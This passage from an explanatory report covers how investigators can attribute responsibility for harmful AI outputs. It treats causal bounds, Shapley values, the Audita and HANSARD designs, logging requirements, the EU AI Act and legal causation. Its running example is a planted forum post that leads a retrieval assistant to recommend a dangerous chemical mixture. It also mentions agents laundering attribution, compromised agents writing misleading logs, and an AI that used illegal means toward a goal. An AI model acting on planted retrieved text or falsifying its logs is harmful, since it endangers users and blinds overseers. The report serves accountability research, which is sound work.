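This is ½ × 0.899 + ½ × 0.09, or about 0.49. The values for the two posts add up to 0.989, the full effect of the pair, whereas degrees of responsibility need not add up to any particular total.

Here are the results of each method when there is no randomness.

| Method | Two posts, either enough | A post and the plumber prompt, both needed |
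|---|---|---|
| PN | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| NESS | both are causes | both are causes |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | the pair is a cause | each is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

A developer therefore can't tell from two equal Shapley values whether removing one input would fix the problem. The Shapley value also assigns half the responsibility to an unopened post, because that post would have produced the harm if introduced alone.

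In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah tested Shapley values on an artificial system with three steps, two of which had to go wrong together to cause the failure. The estimated values were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, and their sum of 0.909 was close to the exact total of 0.91. This confirms that the software computes Shapley values correctly in a small case, but not that each of those two steps should get half the blame.

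Methods can also rank factors differently. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) notes that a method based on the smallest set of changes can rank a factor that matters in one small combination above a factor that matters in hundreds of slightly larger ones. The Shapley value gives the second factor more weight. That weighting may be better for deciding which weakness to fix across many future runs, but most of those combinations did not occur in the run under dispute.

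*FunnelAudit* (2026) tested whether such averages can identify which controls were responsible for individual incidents in recommender systems. Where the system's controls had caused an item to be included, the control with the highest Shapley-type score was a responsible one in 96% to 100% of incidents. For a similar average that weights all combinations equally, the figure was 87% to 100%. The averages can fail because they include combinations in which the actual outcome would not have occurred.

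### Audita's gate and grades

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, combine several of these ideas in a system for teams of AI agents and robots. It works from signed, sealed records and has two main stages:

1. A "production gate" checks whether each command's intended effect actually happened and contributed to the harm. It discards commands whose effects never arrived, which removes pre-empted causes.
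2. The system applies the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to the remaining commands. It grades each cause as 1 divided by the number of factors in the cause plus the number of facts held fixed.

When either of two commands alone would have produced the harm, the cause consists of both commands and nothing needs to be held fixed, so each command gets a score of one half. Audita treats a required action that nobody took, such as an order to halt, as a separate factor. It then replays the events without each proposed cause in turn, and drops any cause whose removal doesn't reduce the risk enough.

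Du and Chen tested Audita on CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot incidents based on the structures of 42 real accident records. The scores measure the distance between the reported and true degrees of responsibility, so lower scores are better.

| Method | Error for overdetermined harms | Average error over five structures |
|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0 | 0 |
| Audita without its rules about duties | 0.67 | 0.37 |
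| Language model reading the whole log | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Changing one step at a time | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Shapley values | 0.83 | 0.45 |

In one of the structures, a command was locked out before it could have any effect. That structure's log is identical to the log of a case where two commands both took effect, so any method that reads only the log must give the same answer for both. In 300 accidents with no culprit, Audita never named one, while the language models named one every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE".

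A perfect score on this benchmark shows that Audita applies its definition of responsibility correctly when it has full information about a simulated world. It can't show that the definition is right, because the method's designers also built the benchmark, and its "true" responsibility follows the same kind of graded definition that Audita computes. Shapley values would therefore lose marks even if their errors came only from dividing responsibility differently.

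The results on a team of language models solving school maths problems are more informative about practical use, although they rely on a similar definition. The team had a planner, three solvers, an agent that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. The error was 0.16 for the version of Audita that doesn't see the correct answers, 0.22 for Shapley values and 0.59 for a language model judge. With a weaker 7-billion-parameter model, however, Shapley values were more accurate than Audita. Between 95% and 98% of the failures involved both a solver and the agent that combined the answers, so a method that names only one agent would nearly always miss another that was involved.

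### Harms that no single agent could have prevented

An attacker could exploit the but-for test deliberately. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, call this "attribution laundering": spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until removing any one of them makes no difference. They propose a number, the synergy residual, to reveal it:

synergy residual = [effect of removing all agents − sum of the effects of removing each agent alone] / effect of removing all agents

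Each effect is the fall in the probability of harm when agents are removed and the remaining agents are free to compensate. If we treat the two posts as agents, removing both lowers the harm rate by 0.989, and removing either one alone lowers it by 0.09. The residual is (0.989 − 0.18) / 0.989, or 0.82. A value near 1 means that the harm came from the combination and no member could have prevented it alone. If two agents were both necessary and nothing else could cause the harm, the residual would be −1.

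Sardianos and colleagues have not tested the residual. They describe HANSARD as an architecture, not a working system, and say nobody has studied how the residual behaves when a system is partly redundant. A simple case suggests that it can miss laundering. Suppose the harm requires agent C and also either A or B. Removing C prevents the harm, but removing A or B alone does not, so the residual is 0, the same as if C had acted alone, even though A and B are redundant. The residual could also raise false alarms, because engineers often install duplicate agents to keep a service running when one fails.

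HANSARD also uses the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, but Sardianos and colleagues argue that the degree of responsibility doesn't carry over to it. The original formula counts facts that would have to change, whereas the modified definition holds facts at their actual values. So they separately report the number of agents whose inaction had to be held fixed. Audita keeps a degree of responsibility by also counting the members of the cause. Two investigators using the same definition may therefore report different numbers.

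### Dividing one harm between two factors

Luo and colleagues ask how to divide responsibility for lung cancer in a worker who smoked and was exposed to asbestos. In the data they use, the risk was 4.51% with both exposures, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 0.12% with neither. They make three assumptions about the causes:

- There is no confounding of either exposure.
- Neither exposure ever prevents cancer.
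- Neither exposure affects whether the other occurs.

They also need a rule for sharing responsibility. The simplest gives a factor all the responsibility if it alone made the difference, splits responsibility equally if both were needed or either was enough, and gives neither any if the cancer would have occurred anyway. The share for smoking is then:

(risk with both + risk with smoking − risk with asbestos − risk with neither) / (2 × risk with both)

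This equals the Shapley value divided by the risk with both exposures. The harm rates don't determine exactly how many cases belong to each pattern, but that number cancels out under this rule. Smoking's share is 51.8%, asbestos's is 45.6% and the remaining 2.7% is background risk. Each of the two planted posts has a share of just under 50%.

The shares are similar, but the mechanisms are nearly opposite. At least two thirds of the cancers required both exposures, while at least four fifths of the harmful answers needed only one post. The difference shows up in PN, which under the same assumptions is 0.85 for smoking and 0.79 for asbestos, but only 0.09 for each post.

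Retrieved text can break these assumptions, because documents sometimes prevent harm and one post might lead an agent to search for the other.

Another approach drops the assumption that factors never prevent harm. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give the example of a bank that checks men's credit and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Changing only her gender would lead to a failed credit check, and changing only her credit would still leave her rejected outright, so neither factor passes the but-for test. If we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, changing her gender gets her the loan, so her gender was the cause.

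Probabilistic Causal Impact averages over many choices of which facts to hold fixed and produces a graded score. Its scores agreed with the yes-or-no theory in all ten checks on an artificial model that included overdetermination and pre-emption. When the method held no facts fixed, it wrongly ranked Alice's credit above her gender.

The method needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened in the same case under different conditions. For a language model, this means choosing a coupling, so a precise score may depend on an assumption that the data can't test. The analyst must also decide how much weight to give each possible cause, each set of fixed facts and each alternative value. Sampling can miss a rare combination that matters.

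### Do these scores contain a moral choice?

Luo and colleagues calculated shares for the same worker under four sharing rules.

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing between active factors | 52% | 46% | 3% |
| More weight on the worker's own vulnerability | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| More weight on smoking | 61–62% | 35–36% | 2% |
| More weight on the workplace | 40–41% | 56–57% | 2% |

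The cancer rates are identical in every row. Whether smoking or asbestos is mainly responsible depends on how one judges a worker who smokes compared with an employer who exposes workers to asbestos. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to others.

Even a rule that looks neutral can contain such a judgement. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two self-driving cars that crash at an icy junction because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60%. The paper's Shapley-based method assigns 0.64 of the responsibility to the first car and 0.24 to the second, leaving 0.12 for the chance that both would have skidded anyway. The car with the better grip receives more responsibility because it had the better chance of avoiding the crash.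 This principle is defensible, but a court might reasonably decide that two drivers who made the same choice are equally at fault. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

Shapley values are sometimes defended as the only way to divide a total while satisfying a short list of fairness conditions. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which concerns database queries, argues that those conditions do not single out one valid measure of responsibility. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) likewise concludes that no method is best, because desirable properties conflict. The choice of method can have large effects. In experiments with a card game, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) found that correcting two undesirable properties of the modified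 Halpern-Pearl definition changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total.

The objection is persuasive against presenting a percentage of blame as a measurement, but much weaker against the causal findings used to calculate it. Whether either post alone was enough to cause the harm is a factual question, which an investigator can largely answer from the four harm rates. Wright and Puppe make a similar distinction when they urge lawyers to keep causation separate from responsibility. An investigator can report the harm rate for each combination of inputs and state which sharing rule, if any, produced the percentages.

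Audita makes part of this choice visible by reporting breaches of duty separately from causation. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. They also show that causation alone is a poor basis for blame, because a malicious agent could have a policy of issuing a harmful command only after an innocent agent sends it a message. The innocent message would then be a but-for cause of the harm.

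Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should expect to bear given what they know. Halpern describes a firing squad of ten in which one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The person with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of one tenth.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether people judge responsibility in these ways. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes work by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility to members of a group playing a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted their judgements better than a simple but-for model or one based on the size of each player's error. But Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Saxena and colleagues in which no formal measure consistently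 matched people's judgements.

People also distinguish between causes that a counterfactual test treats alike. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, a person gave an AI an innocuous goal and the AI used illegal means to achieve it. Participants rated the AI higher than the person for both causality and blame. If the harm required both the person's request and the AI's choice, each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

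## Which data and records narrow the bounds?

The two harm rates p1 and p0 often leave a wide range for the probability of necessity (PN). The range can be much narrower if an investigator also knows what kind of request the user made, or what the assistant wrote before its final answer. Whether the investigator can learn this depends on what the operator saved before the dispute began.

### Splitting cases by type

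A covariate is a characteristic that a case had before the exposure, such as the type of request. Dawid and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of person, and the table applies their figures to the drain case. In the table, the forum post makes harmful answers more common when users ask how to clear a drain. It makes them less common when users ask whether to mix two products, perhaps because the model's answer then draws on the reply that warns of chlorine.

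| Type of request | Harm rate with the post | Harm rate without it | Range for PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to clear a drain | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.80 to 1 |
| Whether to mix two products | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0 to 1 |
| Both, ignoring the type | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.50 to 1 |
| Both, averaging over the types | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.67 to 1 |

If the log contains the request, the investigator uses the row for that request's type. The lower limit, which is 0.50 when the type is ignored, then either rises to 0.80 or falls to 0.

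Knowing the types of request still helps if the disputed request is missing from the log. Five sixths of the harmful answers that follow the post respond to the first type of request, so the average lower limit is 5/6 × 0.80 + 1/6 × 0, or 0.67. Ignoring the type gives only 0.50, because the harm that the post prevents in one group offsets some of the harm that it causes in the other. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (Deja, 2026) cites a proof by Dawid and Musio that averaging raises the lower limit only in such cases, where the relative risk is above 1 for some types and below 1 for others.

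Splitting can also reduce the upper limit. Suppose that for half of all requests the harm rate is 0.90 with the post and 0.60 without it, and for the other half it is 0.30 with the post and zero without it. Ignoring the type gives rates of 0.60 and 0.30, which put PN between 0.50 and 1. But PN is at most 0.44 for the first type and exactly 1 for the second, and its average over the harmful outputs of both types lies between 0.50 and 0.58. Two claimants could therefore cite the same overall relative risk of 2, but only the one with the second type of request would have a good case.

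Stratification can narrow the bounds only modestly in real data. Deja reports that Kuroki and Cai divided 192 patients in a breast-cancer study into strata and bounded the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) between 0 and 0.168. Without the strata, the range was 0 to 0.237. The upper limit fell by more than a quarter, but the lower limit stayed at zero, so it was still possible that the exposure made no difference to anyone.

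### How many strata are enough?

Finer strata give narrower ranges in theory, but each stratum needs enough cases. Fifteen yes-or-no characteristics produce 32,768 combinations. Deja cites a simulation with five million experimental and five million observational records, in which only 529 of these combinations appeared more than 1,300 times in each dataset.

Most of the distinctions between types of case are unnecessary. The lower limit on PNS is the largest of four expressions, and the upper limit is the smallest of another four. Deja proves that merging two types does not widen the range if the same pair of expressions gives the limits for both. There are 16 possible pairs, so 16 well-chosen strata can narrow the range as much as the full set of characteristics. The limits on PN have only two expressions each, so by the same reasoning four strata are enough. In the drain table the two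 types must stay separate, because the lower limit is 1 − p0/p1 for one type and zero for the other.

Those strata are hard to find. Grouping cases by general similarity can fail, because the most obvious differences between users may have nothing to do with how the post affects the answer. Deja instead groups cases by their predicted outcomes and exposures. In simulations with 1,500 people, this grouping achieved 80% to 85% of the narrowing that the full set of characteristics allowed.

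An investigator should form the strata on one part of the data and calculate the limits on another, because strata chosen to fit a sample also fit its noise. Deja's intervals, which choose the deciding expressions on separate data, contained the true limits in 93% to 100% of simulated samples. Ordinary intervals contained them in as few as 78.5%.

An investigator who can rerun the exact request does not need to sort requests into types, or strata, because the disputed request is its own stratum. Strata are useful when the original conversation is lost or the model is no longer available, leaving only data on many other users. In an agent's run, the covariates also include everything the agent did before it read the post, and the investigator can hold all of it fixed by restarting the run from that point.

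### Looking between the input and the output

A mediator is something that the exposure affects and that in turn affects the outcome. Suppose the household assistant consists of two models. One summarises the search results, and the other writes the answer from the summary without access to the results. The mediator is whether the summary recommends the dangerous mixture.

The numbers here come from an example by Dawid and colleagues. The summary recommends the mixture in 25% of runs with the post and 2.5% without it. The answer is harmful after 90% of the summaries that recommend the mixture and 10% of those that don't. The overall harm rates are therefore 30% with the post and 12% without it, which put PN between 0.60 and 1. Including the data on the mediator, which is whether the summary recommends the mixture, narrows the range to between 0.60 and 0.76.

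The upper limit falls because the post can cause harm only by changing the summary in a way that changes the answer. The post can add the recommendation to the summary in at most 25% of runs, and this can turn the answer harmful in at most 90% of those, or 22.5% of all runs. The post could also make the answer harmful by removing a recommendation, but only in another 0.25% of runs. Dividing the total of 22.75% by the harm rate of 30% gives an upper limit of 0.76. The lower limit never changes when investigators know only how the mediator behaves in general.

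Those limits apply when the mediator in the disputed case is unknown, as it often is with a patient. But the assistant's log can contain the actual summary. The two models also draw their random numbers separately, so the investigator can bound each link and multiply the results. The same figures then give the following ranges.

| What the log shows | Share of harmful runs with the post | Range for PN |
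|---|---|---|
| The summary recommends the mixture | 75% | 0.80 to 1 |
| The summary does not recommend it | 25% | 0 to 0.03 |
| No summary in the log | all | 0.60 to 0.76 |

In the first row, the lower limit is (1 − 0.025/0.25) × (1 − 0.10/0.90), or 0.80. In the second row, the post could have mattered only by removing a recommendation that the summary would otherwise have included. This happened in at most 2.5 of every 75 runs whose summary lacks one. One saved paragraph can therefore narrow the range more than any number of extra samples of the final answer.

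This calculation requires the whole effect to pass through the summary. If a single model writes a plan and then an answer, the post is still in its context for the answer, so the plan carries only part of the effect. A partial mediator can still lower the upper limit, as in one example from Dawid and colleagues where it falls from 1 to 0.81. In another of their examples, the formula for partial mediators gives 0.95 and the simple formula gives 0.88, so an investigator should calculate both and use the lower one.

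An investigator can set the mediator, in this case the plan, by writing either kind of plan into the model's context, with or without the post, and then sample the rest of the answer many times. Medical researchers can rarely set a mediator in a patient.

### When only part of the causal structure is known

The formulas above assume a complete diagram of which variables affect which. In *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, Xie and Li (2026) use whatever part of the diagram is known. Like Tian and Pearl, they have a computer search all possible mixtures of case types for the lowest and highest probability. Each known fact about the causal structure and each available dataset rules out some of the mixtures.

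The method can combine separate data sets, even if none records all the variables. For example, one might give harm rates by type of request and another by the user's language. The method can also include a mediator, but the constraints then involve products of unknown quantities, which makes the search harder. In simulations, the resulting ranges for PNS were consistently narrower than Tian and Pearl's.

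The narrower range depends on the diagram being correct. If the diagram shows the post affecting the answer only through the summary, but the second model can also open the link, the calculated range may exclude the true value.

*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (Shu, Wang and Li, 2025) provides formulas for outcomes with more than two values. These could suit a harm criterion that separates refusals, partial answers and full answers.

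### What ordinary logs add to an experiment

Combining an experiment with observations of ordinary behaviour can narrow the bounds, as in the hypothetical lawsuit over Mr. A's drug. Ang Li and Pearl work out when the observations narrow the bounds enough to be worth collecting. In their simulated example, 53% of people escape a virus when researchers vaccinate them and 48% when they don't. So the share who would escape only if vaccinated (the PNS) is between 5% and 52%. Adding a survey of 1,500 people who chose for themselves whether to be vaccinated narrows this to between 33% and 41%.

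The same figures give a very different result for PN. In the survey, 14% of people took the vaccine and stayed well, and 50% did not take it and caught the virus. By Tian and Pearl's formula, PN is at most (0.52 − 0.50)/0.14, or about 0.14. The vaccine would protect at least a third of the population, but most of those people chose not to take it, so it made no difference to at least 86% of the vaccinated people who stayed well. So a claim about one person's outcome can be weak even when the exposure has a large effect on the population.

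Li and Pearl also give a formula for estimating in advance how much the survey will narrow the bounds. It assumes that all possible survey results are equally likely. For the vaccine, it predicts that the lower limit on PNS will rise by 0.22 and the upper limit will fall by 0.23. In another example, 10% of customers buy a car when offered a discount and 90% buy it without one. The expected rise in the lower limit is only 0.01, so Li and Pearl advise the dealer to skip the survey.

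The expected gain is largest when both rates are close to one half, but logs can still be useful for rare harms. If both rates are 1%, the expected gain is only 0.005, but that is half the width of the whole range, which is 0.01.

For a language model, logs add nothing to a test that reruns the exact request, because the test already removes confounding. Logs can help an operator who has data on many users. The formula for the probability of necessity (PN) needs experimental data only from the unexposed group, so the operator doesn't need to deliberately show anyone the dangerous post. The operator could block the post in a random sample of conversations and let the search tool run normally in the rest.

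### How much data is enough?

Ang Li, Ruirui Mao and Pearl calculate how many cases are enough to estimate the bounds on PNS to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. That number depends on how many measured rates appear in the expression that sets the bound.

| Expression that decides the limit | Experimental cases | Observational cases |
|---|---|---|
| One rate | 385 | 385 |
| The difference between two rates | 1,537 | 1,537 |
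| A combination of four rates | 6,147 | 6,147 |

These figures allow for the worst case. In simulations, the average error was below 0.05 with about 300 cases of each kind. But some samples of 385 or 1,537 gave a lower limit above the true PNS, and this did not happen with 6,147. The later analysis that put the worst case at 1,921 reduces the number of cases required, but each stratum still needs its own. Sixteen strata with 1,537 cases each would require almost 25,000 of each kind.

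Estimating PN can require far more data. Suppose the post appears in 1% of an operator's conversations, a tenth of these turn harmful, and the harm rate elsewhere is 0.1%. Only one conversation in 1,000 then contains both the post and the harm, and estimating the limit on PN to within 0.05 from population data would take between four and five million conversations of each kind. If the investigator can rerun the disputed request, and its harm rates are 10% with the post and 0.1% without it, a few thousand samples are enough. Records that make a rerun possible can therefore be more useful than millions of other conversations.

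### What an operator has to save

The records an investigator needs depend on the claim. Each table row after the first lists what the investigator needs in addition to the first row's records.

| What the investigator wants to know | What the operator must have saved |
|---|---|
| How often the harm occurs with and without an input | The full context, including the system prompt and any stored memories; the exact model version; the temperature and other sampling settings |
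| Which passage was responsible | The source of each passage, and where it begins and ends |
| What the original random draws would have produced | The seeds or generator states; the software and hardware; details of the batch, unless batch size cannot affect the result |
| How closely two runs could have matched | The token probabilities at each step, or a model that can recalculate them |
| Which step of an agent's run mattered | The order of the steps; every tool response; the state of any outside system that the agent read |
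| Whether a fine-tune or new instruction was responsible | The version from before the change and, for a single training example, the training data, their order and the starting weights |

Mahale sets out twelve requirements for AI agents and groups them into levels. The first level above what the law requires lets an investigator reconstruct what happened, using numbered steps, a label for each step's type, the inputs and outputs, and a fixed rule for deciding the outcome. The next level allows replay, which also requires the random draws, token probabilities, software and hardware details, and the state of outside systems. Each tool also needs a label so that a replay does not repeat a real action, such as issuing a refund. The top level covers how long the records last, who holds each part, and how investigators report when a calculation has no valid result.

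Mahale considers the random draws the most important thing to arrange early, because it takes no extra work at the design stage and nobody can do it later. The operator should calculate each draw from the run's identifier and the step number. An ordinary generator produces draws in sequence, so if the assistant makes one extra search after the investigator deletes the post, every later step gets a different draw from the one it had in the original run.

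Token probabilities take the most storage of any record. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the probabilities for a 300-token answer take about 60 megabytes. Mahale expects operators to resist the requirement to store them, and accepts that attribution is possible without them but less precise.

The priorities are different for bounding PN because the bounds need fresh samples. The exact context and a working copy of the model matter most. The original draws are not needed, but they are useful for checking that the restored system reproduces the logged answer.

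Mahale requires that the rule for deciding the outcome must not use a model, because the model's own variation would affect every estimate. This requirement is hard to meet for harmful text. A rule can easily check whether an agent issued a refund, but judging whether an answer encourages violence usually takes a person or another model. If a model is the judge, the operator could save it as well and measure its error rates. No operator has yet tried to follow the specification, and Mahale's statements about cost are based on reasoning, not measurement.

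### Sealing the records

An operator accused of causing harm usually controls the logs, and a compromised agent may write misleading ones. HANSARD, the architecture from Sardianos and colleagues, therefore puts recording outside the agents' control. Separate components record every model call, tool call, message between agents, change to memory and delegated task. They also label the source of each passage, rather than leaving this to the agent. The record includes agents' explanations of their own behaviour, but investigators are not allowed to treat these as evidence of what caused it.

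HANSARD saves a "determinism capsule" for replay, which contains the seed, the sampling settings, the tool responses and a hash of the model version. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. The replay uses the saved tool responses instead of contacting real systems. If an exact replay is impossible, investigators draw many new runs and report an interval.

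In HANSARD, each log entry contains a hash that links it to the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. Entries have consecutive numbers, so a missing entry leaves a gap. Neither safeguard helps if an action never passed through a recording component. HANSARD therefore requires the operator to publish a sealed statement, before the system starts, of what the system will and won't record. A court could then tell whether evidence is missing because someone lost it or because nobody planned to collect it.

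Sardianos and colleagues limit what investigators may claim from each kind of evidence:

- An unsealed log can suggest hypotheses but is not evidence.
- A sealed log from one source supports a description of what the system recorded.
- A claim of causation also requires replays with and without the suspected cause.
- Naming a responsible person or company requires matching records from independent organisations.

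The standard for causation may be too low for a but-for claim. It requires only that the harm rate fall by clearly more than a threshold the investigator chooses. With enough replays, a fall from 0.30 to 0.20 would pass a threshold of 0.05, but the probability of necessity (PN) could still be as low as 0.33. Investigators should report the range for PN along with the fall.

### When the model or the log is gone

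If a developer has deleted a model, an investigator with the complete log can read the post, the request and the answer, but can't draw new samples. The harm rates for that request are unknown unless someone measured them earlier. Other conversations in the log are only observational data, which leave the probability of necessity (PN) anywhere from 0 to 1 unless the investigator can justify exogeneity.

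Testing a newer model instead can be badly misleading. Suppose the retired model gave the dangerous advice in 40% of runs with the post and 30% without it, so PN was at least 0.25. If later training cut the rate without the post to 1% but left the rate with it at 40%, a test of the new model would give a lower limit of 0.975, and the post's author would seem almost certainly responsible because the developer had since improved the model.

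If the model is still available but the log is not, the investigator has to guess the prompt. Small differences in wording can have a large effect, as they did when Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful requests.

Developers of closed services can also change a model without changing its name or telling anyone. Sardianos and colleagues recommend making no causal claim when this could have happened, because the replays may have run on a different model. The hash in the determinism capsule would reveal the change and identify the missing version, but it can't restore the old model.

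As a precaution, investigators could sample the model as soon as someone reports a serious harm, which would take little compute. A few thousand answers with and without each suspected input would preserve estimates of p1 and p0 even if the model later became unavailable. These samples would not help with an input that nobody suspected at the time.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision that significantly affects them based on the output of a high-risk system, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count, such as credit scoring. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

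This right would not help the user with the blocked drain, because general household advice is not a decision of this kind. It would only partly help a rejected loan applicant. As Mahale observes, the organisation must explain what part the system played in the decision, but not which document or step produced the system's output. The duty also does not apply to the company that built the system, which usually knows most about how it works. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it. AlgoSoc takes this to mean mainly the EU's data protection rules.

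Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the duty to keep logs has not yet begun. In July 2026, the EU adopted an amending regulation that postponed this duty because the necessary standards and national authorities were not ready (Council of the European Union, 2026). The duty will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under EU product laws. The amended provision, on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* page, confirms the December date. For 16 months, people can therefore ask for an explanation although the Act does not yet require anyone to have kept the logs behind it.

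An organisation could dispute whether the Article 86 right applies yet. The postponement also covers the section of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk. Until that section applies, the organisation could argue, no system legally counts as high-risk, so nobody can use Article 86. Mahale, however, treats the right as already in force.

Article 12's logging duty, once it begins, may not produce the records that causal claims need. It requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* page lists three purposes for this: identifying risks and major changes, supporting monitoring after the system goes on sale, and letting organisations monitor the systems they use. An operator could meet all three without saving the source of each retrieved passage or the random draws.

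According to Mahale, the Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. A technical standard could fill the gap, but the European Commission's request for one only refers drafters back to Article 12. A draft standard on logging was open for comment until August 2026, but its text is not public.

The Act's retention periods are also badly matched. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years but the logs for only six months, unless other laws require longer. A description of the system could therefore remain available more than nine years after the record of what it did is deleted. Mahale proposes keeping both for the same time, but acknowledges that this could conflict with data protection law, which limits how long organisations may store personal data. HANSARD's partial compromise is to keep the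 hashes for years and the contents for a shorter time. The hashes could later prove that a surviving copy is genuine, but could not replace a deleted log.

Article 73(6), which Mahale also considers to be in force, is the provision closest to a duty to preserve evidence. After reporting a serious incident, a provider must investigate it. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could stop a company from replacing a model before anyone can test it, but the Act doesn't specify which records the investigation should use.

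## How do courts decide whether an exposure caused one person's injury?

Good records can narrow the range for the probability of necessity (PN), but a court must answer yes or no. Judges have faced this problem for decades in cases about drugs, asbestos and radiation, where the evidence is usually only harm rates for groups of people and one person's medical history. They disagree about whether such rates can decide a case. Courts and lawmakers have written separate rules for some claimants who could never pass the usual test.

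### What a claimant has to prove

As Ross explains in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, a negligence claimant must prove that they suffered harm, that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. The usual test for causation is the but-for test. The claimant must prove each element on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. The court then treats what is probable as certain, so a claimant with a 51% chance of being right about causation receives full damages, while one with a 49% chance receives nothing.

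The standard applies to each element separately, so a claimant can win even when the elements are probably not all true. If breach and causation are independent and each has a probability of 0.6, the claimant meets the standard on both, although the probability that both are true is only 0.36.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the standard is a number. Wright (2011), in *Proving Causation*, argues that a judge or jury must form at least a minimal belief about what happened in the particular case, and that group statistics can't produce such a belief without evidence specific to that case. California's Evidence Code, for example, defines the burden of proof as a "degree of belief" in the mind of whoever decides. In 1998 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld a ruling against a patient whose illness a doctor had failed to diagnose. The courts did not accept a 70% statistical chance that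 prompt treatment would have prevented the injury as proof. If Wright is correct, a PN of 0.7 calculated only from harm rates would not be enough to prove causation in America either.

### General and specific causation

Courts ask whether an exposure can cause this kind of injury (general causation) and whether it caused the claimant's injury (specific causation). The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) is an official guide for US federal judges. One question about specific causation in its chapter *Reference Guide on Toxicology* (Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin, 2025) is how likely the disease would have been without the exposure.

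Population studies mainly address general causation (Green, Freedman and Gordis, *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, previous edition, 2011). Most are also observational because, except in drug trials, researchers cannot ethically expose people to a suspected poison (National Academies, *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment*, 2025). A court that applies the simple bounds on PN to an observational study is therefore assuming exogeneity, which the study can't guarantee.

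Experts often try to get from general to specific causation by elimination. They list the plausible causes of the claimant's illness, rule out as many as they can, and name the most likely one left. Courts call this differential etiology. *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony* (Wong, Gostin and Cabrera, 2025) describes it as a legal invention that doctors don't use. A treating doctor wants to diagnose and treat the patient's disease, and can often do both without knowing what caused it.

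Elimination can still be good evidence, because it changes the comparison group. Suppose a disease affects 10 in 1,000 people without an exposure and 15 in 1,000 with it, so PN is at least 0.33. If a rare gene accounts for 6 of the 10 background cases, people without the gene have a background risk of about 4 in 1,000. If the exposure still adds 5 cases per 1,000 among them, a claimant who tests negative for the gene has a relative risk of 9/4, and PN is at least 0.56. But if the causes of most background cases are unknown, ruling out every known alternative may not raise PN much.

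If a claimant hasn't been tested for a relevant mutation, the defendant can argue that one may have caused the disease. Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* cites an August 2025 Illinois trial in which the jury found for a drug company against a claimant who had colorectal cancer and had not been tested for such a mutation.

For a few diseases, general causation seems to settle specific causation as well. If a disease never occurs without an exposure, p0 is zero and PN is 1. The Manual's chapter on epidemiology calls these signature diseases and gives as examples asbestosis and a vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. In Tortini's *Signature Diseases in the New Reference Manual* (2026), the lawyer Nathan Schachtman objects that doctors knew of the cancer before anyone gave DES to pregnant women, so p0 is not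 zero. This matters little for PN if the relative risk is very high. He raises a more serious problem with asbestosis, which by definition only asbestos causes. In many patients it looks the same as lung scarring of unknown origin, so the parties dispute the diagnosis instead of the cause.

### The Bendectin cases and the doubling of risk

Most claimants have an illness that also occurs without the exposure. In these cases, some courts have required evidence that the exposure more than doubles the risk, since under the usual formula a relative risk of 2 corresponds to a probability of one half that the exposure caused the illness. The best-known rulings concern Bendectin, a morning sickness pill that Merrell Dow sold in the United States until 1983. Many families blamed it for birth defects, although more than 30 published studies had not found that it caused them.

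One of these cases, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, involved two boys with limb defects. In 1993 the U.S. Supreme Court used it to require federal judges to check whether expert evidence is scientifically reliable before a jury hears it. The case then returned to a federal appeals court, which ruled against the boys in 1995. About one baby in 1,000 has such a defect anyway, so the court required evidence of a rate above two in 1,000 among children whose mothers took Bendectin. None of the boys' experts claimed that the drug more than doubled the risk. The court added that a relative risk below 2 tends to disprove causation in the legal sense.

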